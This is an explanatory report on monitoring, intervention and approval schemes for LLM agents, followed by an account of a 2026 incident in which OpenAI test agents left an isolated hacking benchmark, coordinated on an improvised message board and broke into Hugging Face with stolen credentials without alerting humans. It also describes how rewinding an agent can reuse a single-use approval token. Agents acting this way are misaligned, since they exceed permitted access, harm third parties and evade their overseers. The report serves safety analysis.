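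One intervention can easily lead to another. Qwen had the correct answer immediately when asked to name the *Roseanne* star who appears in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened, so the agent started a search, which set off another alarm. The agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotpotQA tasks that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

All the disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues analysed were in tasks the agent would have solved in its first two steps. They therefore recommend blocking interventions during those steps, but this may remove the benefit as well as the harm. On ALFWorld, when the critic could intervene only later in the run, Qwen succeeded on 5.8% of tasks with warnings and 4.3% with rollbacks, compared with 5.8% without the critic.

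The timing of interventions made little difference on HotpotQA. Qwen scored 51% with the critic, 49% with random interventions at the same rate, and 57% with no interventions. Raising the critic's alarm threshold to 70% increased Qwen's score to 54%, but no threshold matched its score without interventions. A critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failures no better than one with 0.6 billion. More detailed warnings raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

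The researchers also estimated the gain from a perfect critic by counting only interventions in runs that would otherwise fail. On HotpotQA, it was 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. Picking the better of two complete runs would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points. A second attempt therefore helps more than correcting the first while it is running, provided that someone can tell which answer is right and neither attempt does lasting damage.

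### Trying the intervention on fifty tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention to estimate *p*, *r* and *d*, and deploying the monitor only if *p* is safely above the threshold. The rates of 12% and 56% come from such a pilot, which used Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks and correctly predicted a gain in the full test of 202 tasks.

Within the pilot, the condition only restates whether recoveries outnumbered disruptions. The separate rates *r* and *d* become useful when the failure rate later changes, but only if they stay roughly the same. In the full test, Qwen failed 94% of the tasks. At that failure rate, the pilot's rates would correctly predict that rollback helps, but they would put the gain at about 8 points, when it was only 1 to 2.

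One reason is that the disruption rate is based on few runs. The published figures are consistent with three runs of each pilot task and 16 successes in total, 9 of which the intervention disrupted. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 33% to 77%.

Chance also affects the recovery and disruption rates, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next without any intervention. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, rerunning it would seem to recover about half its failures and lose about half its successes. A pilot should therefore include a third set of runs in which the agent tries again without intervention. Vasudev and colleagues didn't include one, so their rates partly reflect chance.

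### Several agents on one channel

These experiments tested agents working alone. In a group, several monitors may watch the same run, which makes false alarms more common. If each of five agents has a monitor that wrongly interrupts 5% of good runs, and the monitors' errors are independent, the monitors will together interrupt about 23% of good runs.

A rollback is also harder when other agents have already read the message. In the factory example, the first agent could withdraw its lead time of 3 weeks, but the planner may already have scheduled assembly and the third agent may have hired workers. Rolling back only the first agent would leave these decisions in place. In the detective game, resetting only the flagged agent's step also left any false message in the channel, while restarting the whole game removed it.

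If a false alarm disrupts an agent that had the correct answer, the agent may post a wrong one. Other agents may then build on it, or they may notice the sudden change and object. Recovery and disruption rates measured on a single agent could therefore be too high or too low for a group, so a pilot has to run the whole group and count its final results.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

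An intervention is also unnecessary if the agent would have fixed the problem anyway. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operated websites and desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors (52%) without outside help.

In one run, an agent looking for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. A monitor that intervened immediately might have saved a few steps, but it could also have sent the agent in a new direction.

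| | Errors | Corrected by the agent | Median steps to correction | Longest correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop and browser tasks | 1,202 | 54.8% | 2 | 78 |
| Web-only tasks | 201 | 32.8% | 3 | 48 |

The medians include only errors that the agents eventually corrected, so waiting two steps doesn't resolve half of all errors. The two sets of tasks used different agents, which may explain some of the difference between them. On the desktop and browser tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 61% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. If newer models keep getting better at correcting their own errors, more interventions will be unnecessary.

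Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they corrected every marked error, compared with 21% when they corrected none and 18% when they corrected only some. This suggests that a single uncorrected error can be enough to make a task fail.

Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from their corrections during a run. After correcting one error, agents corrected 76% of later errors of the same type and 48% of later errors of other types. But some types of error may be easy to correct every time, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

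To decide when to wait, a monitor must predict which errors the agent will correct. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that reads the task and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. It combines classifiers trained on past errors with a language model's judgement. Its macro-F1 was 73% to 74%, compared with 62% to 73% from asking the language model alone. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for corrected and uncorrected errors. Each F1 score combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of actual cases that the method finds.

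ReCoF identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agents would not correct. The agents did correct about 30% of the errors that it predicted they wouldn't. These predictions are useful, but many are wrong. The test was also easier than live monitoring because the predictor was given the step at which an error had occurred. The study didn't test any interventions, so it can't show that waiting would have led to better results.

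Waiting is also risky when the next action can't be undone, as with a detective's accusation.

### Repairing only the runs that fail a check

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports much better results from intervention. It is a single-author preprint, though its code and recorded runs are public. It describes both a statistical monitor and a set of simple checks, and the difference between them matters for the result.

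The statistical monitor uses telemetry, meaning measurements software can take without access to the model's internal states. At each step, it records a numerical summary of the text, how uncertain the model was about its tokens, and details of the action, such as which tool was used and whether it returned an error. A network with fixed random connections keeps track of the run so far. Dubey trains only the network's output layer on healthy runs to predict the next step's measurements.

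The monitor then adds up how surprising each step was:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *κ*)

Here *z*ₜ is the prediction error at step *t*, scaled so that typical healthy errors are near zero, and *κ* is a small allowance for normal variation. Suppose *κ* is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 2. If *z*ₜ is 1 at every step, the sum grows by 0.5 each time and sets off the alarm at the fifth step, although no single step was very unusual. The monitor keeps a separate sum for each of the three kinds of measurement and uses the highest.

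The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, but in one test it caught only 54% of ordinary failures and wrongly flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). It also has to be fitted to each system's normal runs. When Dubey fitted it to one model's runs and applied it to another's, it flagged 75% of the second model's healthy runs.

For the repair test, Dubey used the checks instead. One check recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required. Together they caught 96% of the failures and flagged none of the 63 good runs. Dubey had written the checks after reading failures from this set, which gave them an advantage. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks still caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 good runs.

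Dubey rewound 55 failed runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts. The agent then received one of several messages and continued. Each figure is an average of three attempts.

| What the agent was told | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain resampling) | 16% |
| To use the calculator | 28% |
| To check its work | 36% |
| Which check failed, with the values | 36% |
| Which check failed, without the values | 45% |

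After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the 45% result is clearly better than resampling. The messages with values did no better, although nearly half of them contained the correct total. The agents therefore seem to have benefited from knowing where to look, and didn't need the answer itself.

Over all 120 runs in this set, success rose from 52% to 73%. The repairs fixed 25 runs and broke none. The checks flagged no good runs, so *d* was zero, and under Vasudev and colleagues' condition any recovery was a gain.

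The same repair would probably have achieved much less if it had relied on the telemetry monitor's alarms. Suppose it still fixed 45% of the failures it was applied to but ruined half of the good runs the monitor wrongly flagged. The gain would be 0.48 × 0.54 × 0.45 − 0.52 × 0.17 × 0.5, or about 7 points instead of 21.

Checks like these work only when someone can specify what a correct run must contain, and they don't make every failure repairable. In a separate test that planted faults in live runs, returning to an earlier step helped agents that had drifted from their goal, but an agent with a broken tool got the same broken result again.

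### Limiting how often a monitor interferes

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses a failed run and then supervises the next attempt. It links each step to the earlier steps it depended on and looks for unusual parts of the run. A language model uses these findings to explain the failure and write guidance for the next attempt.

Guidance given at the start of a run soon loses its effect. In AgentTether's tests, 99% of agents followed it at first, 71% still did at step 5, and fewer than half did after step 13. AgentTether therefore adds reminders during the run when an agent repeats the same call, drifts from its goal or leaves out a correction.

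The system has three guards meant to prevent over-correction. It intervenes only when it has specific evidence, such as a repeated call. A cooldown spaces out interventions and limits repeated reminders. The system also chooses the least disruptive response available and stops intervening once the agent has made all the expected corrections, unless the agent gets stuck in a loop.

Zhao and colleagues tested guidance and reminders on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in retail, air travel and banking. They gave a Qwen model up to three more attempts at each of 123 tasks it had failed. The model solved 43% of these tasks without help, 60% with guidance, and 69% with both guidance and reminders. Much of the apparent success with both therefore came from the extra attempts.

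The effect of the reminders was clearest in banking. With reminders, agents solved 13 of the 44 tasks they had failed with guidance alone (a 30% recovery rate), but failed 3 of the 39 they had solved (an 8% disruption rate). At these rates, the threshold above which reminders fix more tasks than they break is a failure rate of about 21%. Agents with guidance alone failed 53% of the banking tasks, so the reminders were well worth using. In air travel, they helped in two tasks and hurt in two.

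The three banking tasks that the reminders harmed averaged 29.3 interventions each, compared with 11.3 for the tasks they helped. Repeated warnings about a necessary action sometimes made the agent change its plan instead of carrying out the action. However, three cases are very few, and a run that is already going badly will also set off more warnings.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, limit false interventions in a more formal way. Their method learns rules from past runs, built from events such as repeated actions and tool errors. At each step, *x*ₜ is 1 if any rule applies and 0 otherwise. A score *E* starts at 1 and changes like a gambler's money:

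*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ × exp(*λx*ₜ) / (1 − *q* + *q* exp(*λ*))

Here *q* is a reference rate for how often the rules apply in good runs, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. The monitor intervenes when *E* reaches 1/*α*. If the rules apply no more often than *q* in a good run, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance that *E* ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*.

In the test, *q* was 0.78, *λ* about 0.33 and *α* 0.01, so *E* had to reach 100 before the monitor would intervene. *E* rises by about 6.5% at a step where a rule applies and falls by 23% at a step where none does. If a rule applied at every step, the monitor would intervene after 73 steps. One step where no rule applies cancels about four where one does, which protects runs with only occasional trouble from intervention.

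The full limit on false interventions is higher than *α*. It includes a share of good runs in which the rules apply more often than *q*, which Chen and colleagues set at 10% when they chose the rules. It must also allow for error from learning from a limited sample, and it relies on future runs resembling past ones.

In one test, a monitor could intervene by stopping a run. The test used a small model, Ministral 3 8B, on 120 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The monitor stopped 29 of 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of 22 that would have succeeded. The false intervention rate was therefore 14%, but with only 22 successful runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 33%.

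A stopped run can't recover, so *r* is zero and stopping runs can only reduce the number of successes, which fell here from 22 to 19. The monitor also saved 34% of the tokens, so successes per token rose by about a third. This is worthwhile if the saved computation can go to other tasks, but it doesn't help someone who needs one particular task done.

### Why the results conflict

The large gains and losses come from quite different set-ups:

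| Study | Where interventions happened | Where the agent resumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues | In most runs, including many good ones | At or just after its latest action | −30.0 to +2.8 points in the best versions |
| Dubey | Only in runs that failed a check | At the last fact-gathering step | 45% of failures recovered, against 16% with resampling |
| Zhao and colleagues | Only in retries of failed tasks | At the start, with reminders later | 69% of failures recovered, against 43% with blind retries |
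| Chen and colleagues | In runs where rules applied persistently | Nowhere, because the run ended | 3 of 22 successes lost, 34% of tokens saved |

The baseline failure rate matters, but it can't by itself explain the differences. Dubey's agent failed about 48% of its runs and gained 21 points, but Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks and lost at least 4 points.

False alarms are a more likely explanation for the large losses. Vasudev and colleagues' critic repeatedly interrupted runs that were going well, while Dubey's checks left good runs alone. Zhao and colleagues started with tasks the agent had already failed, so their system could not turn a successful first attempt into a failure. Outside a benchmark, someone would first have to find out which runs had failed.

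In *The Intervention Paradox*, the gains would have been small even with a perfect critic, which false alarms don't explain. The estimated ceilings on those gains imply that rollback recovered 11% to 18% of the failures on HotpotQA, close to the 16% that Dubey got from plain resampling. The tasks are different, so this may be a coincidence. But the similarity would make sense if an agent told only that a critic expects failure has little more to go on than one that simply tries again.

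The type of mistake probably matters too. An agent that added up prices incorrectly can fix the total by checking its work, but one that doesn't know a fact has to find it, and a warning to reconsider doesn't include where to look.

A rollback lets an agent redo only the steps after the rollback point, so going back one action doesn't help if the agent chose the wrong plan ten steps earlier. Wang and colleagues thought that restoring the agent's state would not have saved most of their failed runs, partly because of faults like this. Dubey's rollback kept the conversation through the agent's last search for facts and let the agent redo the rest, which suits errors in the final calculation.

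Models also respond differently to the same kind of intervention. Before recalibration, GLM had 2.5 interventions per task and MiniMax had 2.8. Rollbacks left GLM's HotpotQA score at 70.3%, while MiniMax's fell from 64% to 38%. The number of interventions can't explain a difference that large, and MiniMax seems to be much more easily disrupted.

None of these experiments varies the alarm, the message, the rollback point and the model separately, so their results don't show how much each contributes. A useful test would run the same agent on the same tasks, with alarms from a critic in some runs and from factual checks in others, and pair each kind of alarm with both vague and specific messages.

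The detective game would be a good place to try this with a group of agents. When the suspect-counting monitor holds back an accusation, it could also show the detective that suspects 4 and 11 both still match. The detective would lose one turn but know which suspects to tell apart.

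## Requiring agreement before an irreversible action

The monitors and interventions described so far help only if the error is recognised in time. A group can also forbid agents from taking irreversible steps alone. In the detective game, an accusation would then need the other detectives' consent, and nobody would have to predict which detective is about to make a mistake.

### Telling the team first

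In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) ask what distinguishes a team from people who merely act at the same time. Drivers in a convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic aren't, even though they coordinate their movements.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows how a convoy of two cars can break up although both drivers mean well. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has no reason to go on leading and may speed away. If B recognises his street, he may pull over without a signal. Even if neither happens, B may stop because of engine trouble, and A may wrongly conclude that B knows the way.

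Their solution is a joint commitment that no member can end privately. The members keep the goal until they mutually believe it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. Mutual belief means that everybody believes it, everybody believes that everybody believes it, and so on. An agent that privately concludes the goal is achieved or impossible stops working towards it, but takes on the goal of making this known to the team.

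A detective under this rule would have to announce "I think it's suspect 11" before accusing anyone, and the detective who knows the culprit wears a green shirt could object. The theory has no procedure for continued disagreement, because Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that the members can always reach the correct mutual belief.

### Helicopter pilots who left each other behind

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, Tambe turned this theory into working software after a series of failures among simulated helicopter pilots in 1995 and 1996. One commander broke off an engagement and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. Another pilot finished processing its orders before the others and set off by itself. Another time, the scout crashed into a hillside and the company waited indefinitely for its report. The developers at first wrote a special coordination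 plan for each problem, but new problems kept appearing.

Tambe's system, STEAM, replaces these special plans with about 300 general rules. A joint activity begins in three steps:

1. The leader broadcasts a request to begin, and repeats it if the others don't commit within a time limit.
2. The other members broadcast their commitment in turn.
3. The activity starts once every member has committed.

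An agent that learns that a team activity is finished, impossible or irrelevant has to make sure the team knows before it stops. For example, a pilot who sees an enemy tank on the route tells the others to abandon the flight plan and gives them the tank's position, instead of taking evasive action alone. Giving up the whole mission is also a team activity, so no pilot can do it without consulting the others.

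Announcing everything would take too many messages, so STEAM weighs the cost of a message against the risk of staying silent. An agent sends a message if

*τC*ₘ > *C*꜀

where *τ* is the chance that the others don't already know, *C*ₘ is the cost of the resulting confusion, and *C*꜀ is the cost of the message. Suppose a message costs 5 points and there is a 10% chance that the others don't know. The agent speaks up if confusion would cost 100 points (10 > 5), but not if it would cost 20 (2 < 5). In practice, STEAM uses only rough values such as "low" and "high".

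The rule also has a version for an agent that isn't sure the activity should end. If *δ* is the chance that it should, and a needless cancellation costs *C*ₙ, the agent cancels only if

*δτC*ₘ > *C*꜀ + (1 − *δ*)*C*ₙ

When *δ* is low and a needless cancellation would do a lot of harm, the agent instead reports a possible threat, and the activity continues. An uncertain detective could also sensibly name a suspect without accusing anyone.

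In benchmark runs, STEAM avoided almost all of the earlier failures. Tambe also compared three teams of four pilots under six sets of conditions. The team that used the cost rule and the team that always communicated both completed their missions under all six, but the team that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The third team, which sent only the most critical messages, got stuck even under normal conditions.

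STEAM is better at stopping agents from silently abandoning a joint plan than at correcting false beliefs. If a pilot mistakes a harmless truck for an enemy tank, its message still cancels the flight plan for the whole team. When members disagree about what to do next, they follow the leader, and Tambe leaves negotiation to other research. Before an irreversible action, the other agents need a chance to check the claim behind it.

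### All or nothing

Databases have a stricter procedure for actions with several parts, called two-phase commit. Suppose the factory wants to order parts, book the assembly hall and hire temporary workers, but doing only some of these things would be useless. A coordinator handles the three systems as follows:

1. It asks each system whether it can do its part.
2. Each system prepares the change, reserves what it needs, and records how to complete or undo the work. It then votes yes or no.
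3. If all the systems vote yes, the coordinator tells them to commit. If any system votes no or doesn't answer in time, the coordinator tells them all to undo their preparations.
4. Each system follows this instruction, releases its reservations and confirms that it has finished.

A system that has voted yes can't withdraw its vote, so if the coordinator then crashes, the system has to keep its reservations and wait. The systems can't always determine the outcome without the coordinator, because if one of them has crashed too, the others can't tell whether it has already committed.

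A yes vote means that a system can do its part, not that the plan is a good idea. With the misread lead time of three weeks, the hall might be free in week four and the workers available, so all the systems would vote yes and the factory would commit to the wrong date. To prevent this, somebody would have to add a vote that depends on the contract itself.

A vote could work much better in the detective game. Before an accusation goes through, each of the other detectives could say whether any of their facts rule out the suspect. An innocent suspect fits another detective's three facts about one time in eight, so with two other detectives, a wrong accusation would get past both about one time in 64. The real culprit fits everybody's facts, so a correct accusation would always go through if the detectives read the line-up correctly.

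The wording of the question matters a lot. If the detectives were asked whether they believed suspect 11 was the culprit, those with only three facts would often think another suspect was more likely and block a correct accusation.

### How many votes to require

In many decisions, no agent has a fact that settles the question, so the agents can only vote using their own fallible judgement. The group then has to choose a quorum, the minimum number of votes needed to act.

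Take the five agents from the example of the unilateralist's curse, each of which wrongly favours a harmful act with probability *p* = 16%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least *k* of them favour it is

P(at least *k* votes) = Σ C(5, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)⁵⁻ʲ

where the sum runs from *j* = *k* to 5 and C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* agents out of five. For a beneficial act that each agent recognises with a probability of 84%, the same formula applies with *p* = 84%.

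| Votes required | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 3% | 97% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring just a second vote removes most of the danger and blocks almost no good actions. Requiring unanimity is very safe, but it blocks more than half of the good actions.

The best quorum depends on how much worse it is to carry out a harmful action than to block a beneficial one. If half of all proposals are harmful, requiring four votes instead of three is worthwhile if carrying out a harmful action is more than about 5 times as bad as blocking a beneficial one, and requiring five instead of four is worthwhile only if it is about 145 times as bad. Some irreversible actions may well be that bad, but most aren't.

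These figures get much worse if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance in their errors comes from a common source, a majority approves the harmful act about 11% of the time instead of 3%. If all five always make the same error, every quorum approves the harmful act 16% of the time and the beneficial one 84% of the time, just as a single agent would. Five copies of one model that read the same messages probably fall between these cases.

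Repeated votes also raise the chance that a group will approve a harmful action. If a majority has about a 3.2% chance of approving the action in each vote, an agent that can propose it ten times has a 28% chance of getting it approved at least once, assuming the votes are independent. A group can prevent this by allowing another vote only when someone presents new evidence.

### Agents that tell others different things

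A vote also requires the agents to agree on how everybody voted. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease consider generals who surround a city and have to agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. A broken computer can likewise send conflicting information to different parts of a system.

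Three agents can't cope with even one such fault. Suppose agent A tells B to accuse and tells C to wait. B truthfully tells C that A said "accuse". C has two conflicting messages and can't tell whether A sent different instructions or B is misreporting what A said. With a fourth agent, C gets another report and can follow the majority.

In general, if up to *f* agents may behave in arbitrary ways, the group needs

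*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

agents in total, so it takes four to tolerate one faulty agent and seven to tolerate two. Lamport and colleagues prove this for messages that carry no proof of who originally said what.

Counting votes is one way to understand the number. The *f* faulty agents may never reply, so the group must be able to decide with *n* − *f* votes. But the missing votes may belong to honest agents that are slow, in which case *f* of the votes that did arrive could come from faulty agents. That would leave *n* − 2*f* honest votes, which outnumber the faulty ones only if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

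Many groups of language models can avoid this problem. In the detective game, every agent reads the same channel, so no agent can tell two others different things, and ordinary software can count the votes. The condition matters more when agents send each other private messages.

Such agreement also doesn't make the decision correct. If four agents run on the same model and all read the smudged 8 as a 3, all four are faulty in the same way and will easily agree on the wrong lead time.

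### Votes and approvals among language models

Language models often influence each other before they vote. An agent that withholds its dissent, as some did in Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, adds a vote but no independent judgement. Agents could share facts first and then vote secretly, so that each one votes on the evidence without seeing the other votes.

Li and colleagues' experiments showed that longer discussion doesn't reliably lead to correct agreement. A group may also fail to decide at all. In the asymmetric detective game, Qwen and Llama agents often ran out of turns even though Accuser could make an accusation without anyone's permission. Requiring consent would take extra turns, so agents would probably run out more often unless the turn limit also rose.

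Approval by a single agent, which Cemri and colleagues tried in ChatDev, is quicker than a vote, but that agent may approve the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of their 95 failed runs. Of these 44 failures, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, and 6 with a garbled handoff. Some verifiers accepted an invented fact, some reached the same wrong decision from the same information, and some checked a solution to a task the user never set. These cases suggest that an approver needs access to the original task and evidence, because the other agents' account of them may already be wrong. The figures don't show how often verifiers catch mistakes, since all of these runs failed.

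None of these experiments tested a vote taken immediately before an irreversible action, so the error rates in the table above remain theoretical for language models.

### Paying Bob twice

Restoring an agent after an irreversible action can make the damage worse. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob, then contacts a service that confirms receipts. The service sends a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so it has no memory of having paid and pays Bob again.

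Banks and other services have a standard protection against duplicate requests: each request carries a unique identifier, and the service ignores a second request with the same one. This works for ordinary programs, which can resend the same request. When a language model retries, it rewrites the request and may generate a different identifier, so the bank treats the two requests as separate payments. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to make it always choose the most likely token, doesn't fully solve the problem, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

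Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All 10 runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. With so few trials, the true rate of duplicates after a restore could be as low as about 69%, but the difference is too large to be chance. They deliberately placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the experiment shows the effect of a badly timed restore but not how often one occurs.

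They also collected reports of repeated or lingering side effects from 12 popular agent frameworks and tools. Users of CrewAI described emails going out twice, and users of the automation tool n8n described repeated charges. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that rewinding can't undo effects outside the system. These reports show that the problem occurs in real software, but not how often, and some concern ordinary duplicate calls unrelated to a restore.

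A malicious payee could also exploit the weakness. If Bob controls the receipt service, he can make the agent crash after every payment and collect another $500 each time. The bank's records would show a series of normal transfers with different identifiers.

### Making a repeated request harmless

The simplest fix is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, derive the identifier from the purpose of the payment, such as "invoice 1042, first instalment". A restored agent's request would then carry the same identifier however the model worded it. The bank would also have to reject a request that reused the identifier with a different amount. Somebody would have to define what counts as the same action, which is easy for invoice payments and harder for emails.

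Zheng and colleagues propose a more general method, also called ACRFence. It keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent's own memory. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with this log:

- If the request has the same meaning as a logged one, ACRFence returns the old response without repeating the action.
- If the request differs in substance, for instance because it names another recipient, ACRFence blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work.
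- If the request would reuse a permission that the agent has already spent, ACRFence warns the agent before the call.

They haven't built this system yet. The comparing model could also make mistakes. If it mistook a second legitimate payment for a repeat, somebody would go unpaid. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related system, Crab, which gives a restored agent stored responses so that it doesn't repeat actions it has completed.

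### Preparing, committing and compensating

Developers can also put the irreversible step as late as possible in the work. In the factory, the agents could reserve the hall, ask an agency for a quote and draft the contracts, all of which they can still cancel. They would sign only after somebody had compared the delivery date with the scan. This staged execution sets a definite point for a vote or check, and any error found before then does little harm.

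The software should save a new checkpoint immediately after the irreversible step, so that an agent that crashes later doesn't restart from a point before that step. The agent may still crash in the short time between the bank accepting the payment and the software saving the checkpoint, so a restored agent should check with the bank whether the payment exists before trying again.

After a harmful action, the agents may be able to take a compensating action, such as requesting a refund or cancelling a booking. This differs from a rollback because the original action still happened. Bob may refuse to return the money, the agency may charge a cancellation fee, and a customer who has read an email will still know what it said. The system also needs to prevent compensating actions from being repeated, since an agent that crashes after issuing a refund may issue it again when it restarts.

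### Asking a person

A person can approve the final step, adding a judgement that doesn't come from the same model. Wang and colleagues estimated that human review could have caught the error in 31 of their 95 failed runs, though they didn't consider it the most direct remedy for any of them. Their estimate is based on reading the logs, since none of those runs involved a person. Human approval probably works best for a few important actions, because someone who must approve every file edit is likely to stop reading the requests.

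Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also defeat an approval requirement, as Zheng and colleagues show with an agent that deletes customer data. A manager approves deleting Alice's data, and the agent receives a token, a digital permission meant for a single use. After the agent deletes the data, a dishonest employee rewinds it to the moment after the approval, when it still had the token, and tells it to delete Bob's data.

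In the experiment, a service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted the reused token both times. A service that kept its own list of used tokens rejected every attempt. The list worked because rewinding the agent couldn't change it. Naming Alice in the approval would add protection, since the service could then refuse to delete Bob's data even if the token was unused.

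## Unauthorized actions by groups of agents in 2026

Requiring a vote or human approval prevents unauthorized actions only if agents can't take those actions without it. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had permitted this, and many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

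Two reports from August 2026 describe the case in detail. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), presents what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for the safety research group Redwood Research.

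### How the agents found each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

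Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), though some of these may be very hard rather than impossible. The 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

On July 8, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal service for installing software, so it left a request for ideas there. Other agents found the request and began posting their own messages. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the agents that OpenAI had launched never used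 the service as a message board.

### Who noticed, and when

Agents had left each other notes in the same service since May, and people at OpenAI had seen some of this activity before the attack.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged network scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run with an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
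| July 5 | The shared service had failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 13–16 | Hugging Face had found an intruder in its systems | It shut the agents out and disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and stopped the ExploitGym runs |
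| July 20 | OpenAI found stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's investigation | It informed Hugging Face and went public the next day |

Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm on July 19 came eight days after the break-in began and was about separate activity on OpenAI's own systems, so its monitoring didn't identify the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

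The responders knew about a message board on June 27, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response weren't aware of its existence or significance when they dealt with the outage in July. As with the agents in a hidden-profile task, some people at OpenAI had an important fact that didn't reach everyone who needed it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

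Erasing the messages on July 6 did not stop agents from communicating, because the impossible tasks remained and OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents were exchanging messages again by a different method.

### From one discovery to 700 attackers

On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got into part of Hugging Face's systems, and another agent then did the same and posted instructions. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose quickly from about 20%. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. In total, about 700 agents took part.

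A shared channel makes rare discoveries matter much more. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. The others then only have to read its message to learn how.

The agents also organised their work. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, occasionally after other agents pressed them to.

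The agents had rules for holds and vetoes, but these didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Objections that stayed on the board

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

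A third agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked complied. The agent that vetoed the email has the same name as the one that found the Hugging Face credentials, so it seems to have objected to deceiving a person while taking a leading part in the break-in.

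No agent is known to have alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to do it, and some posted on the message board instead. One agent that continued reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

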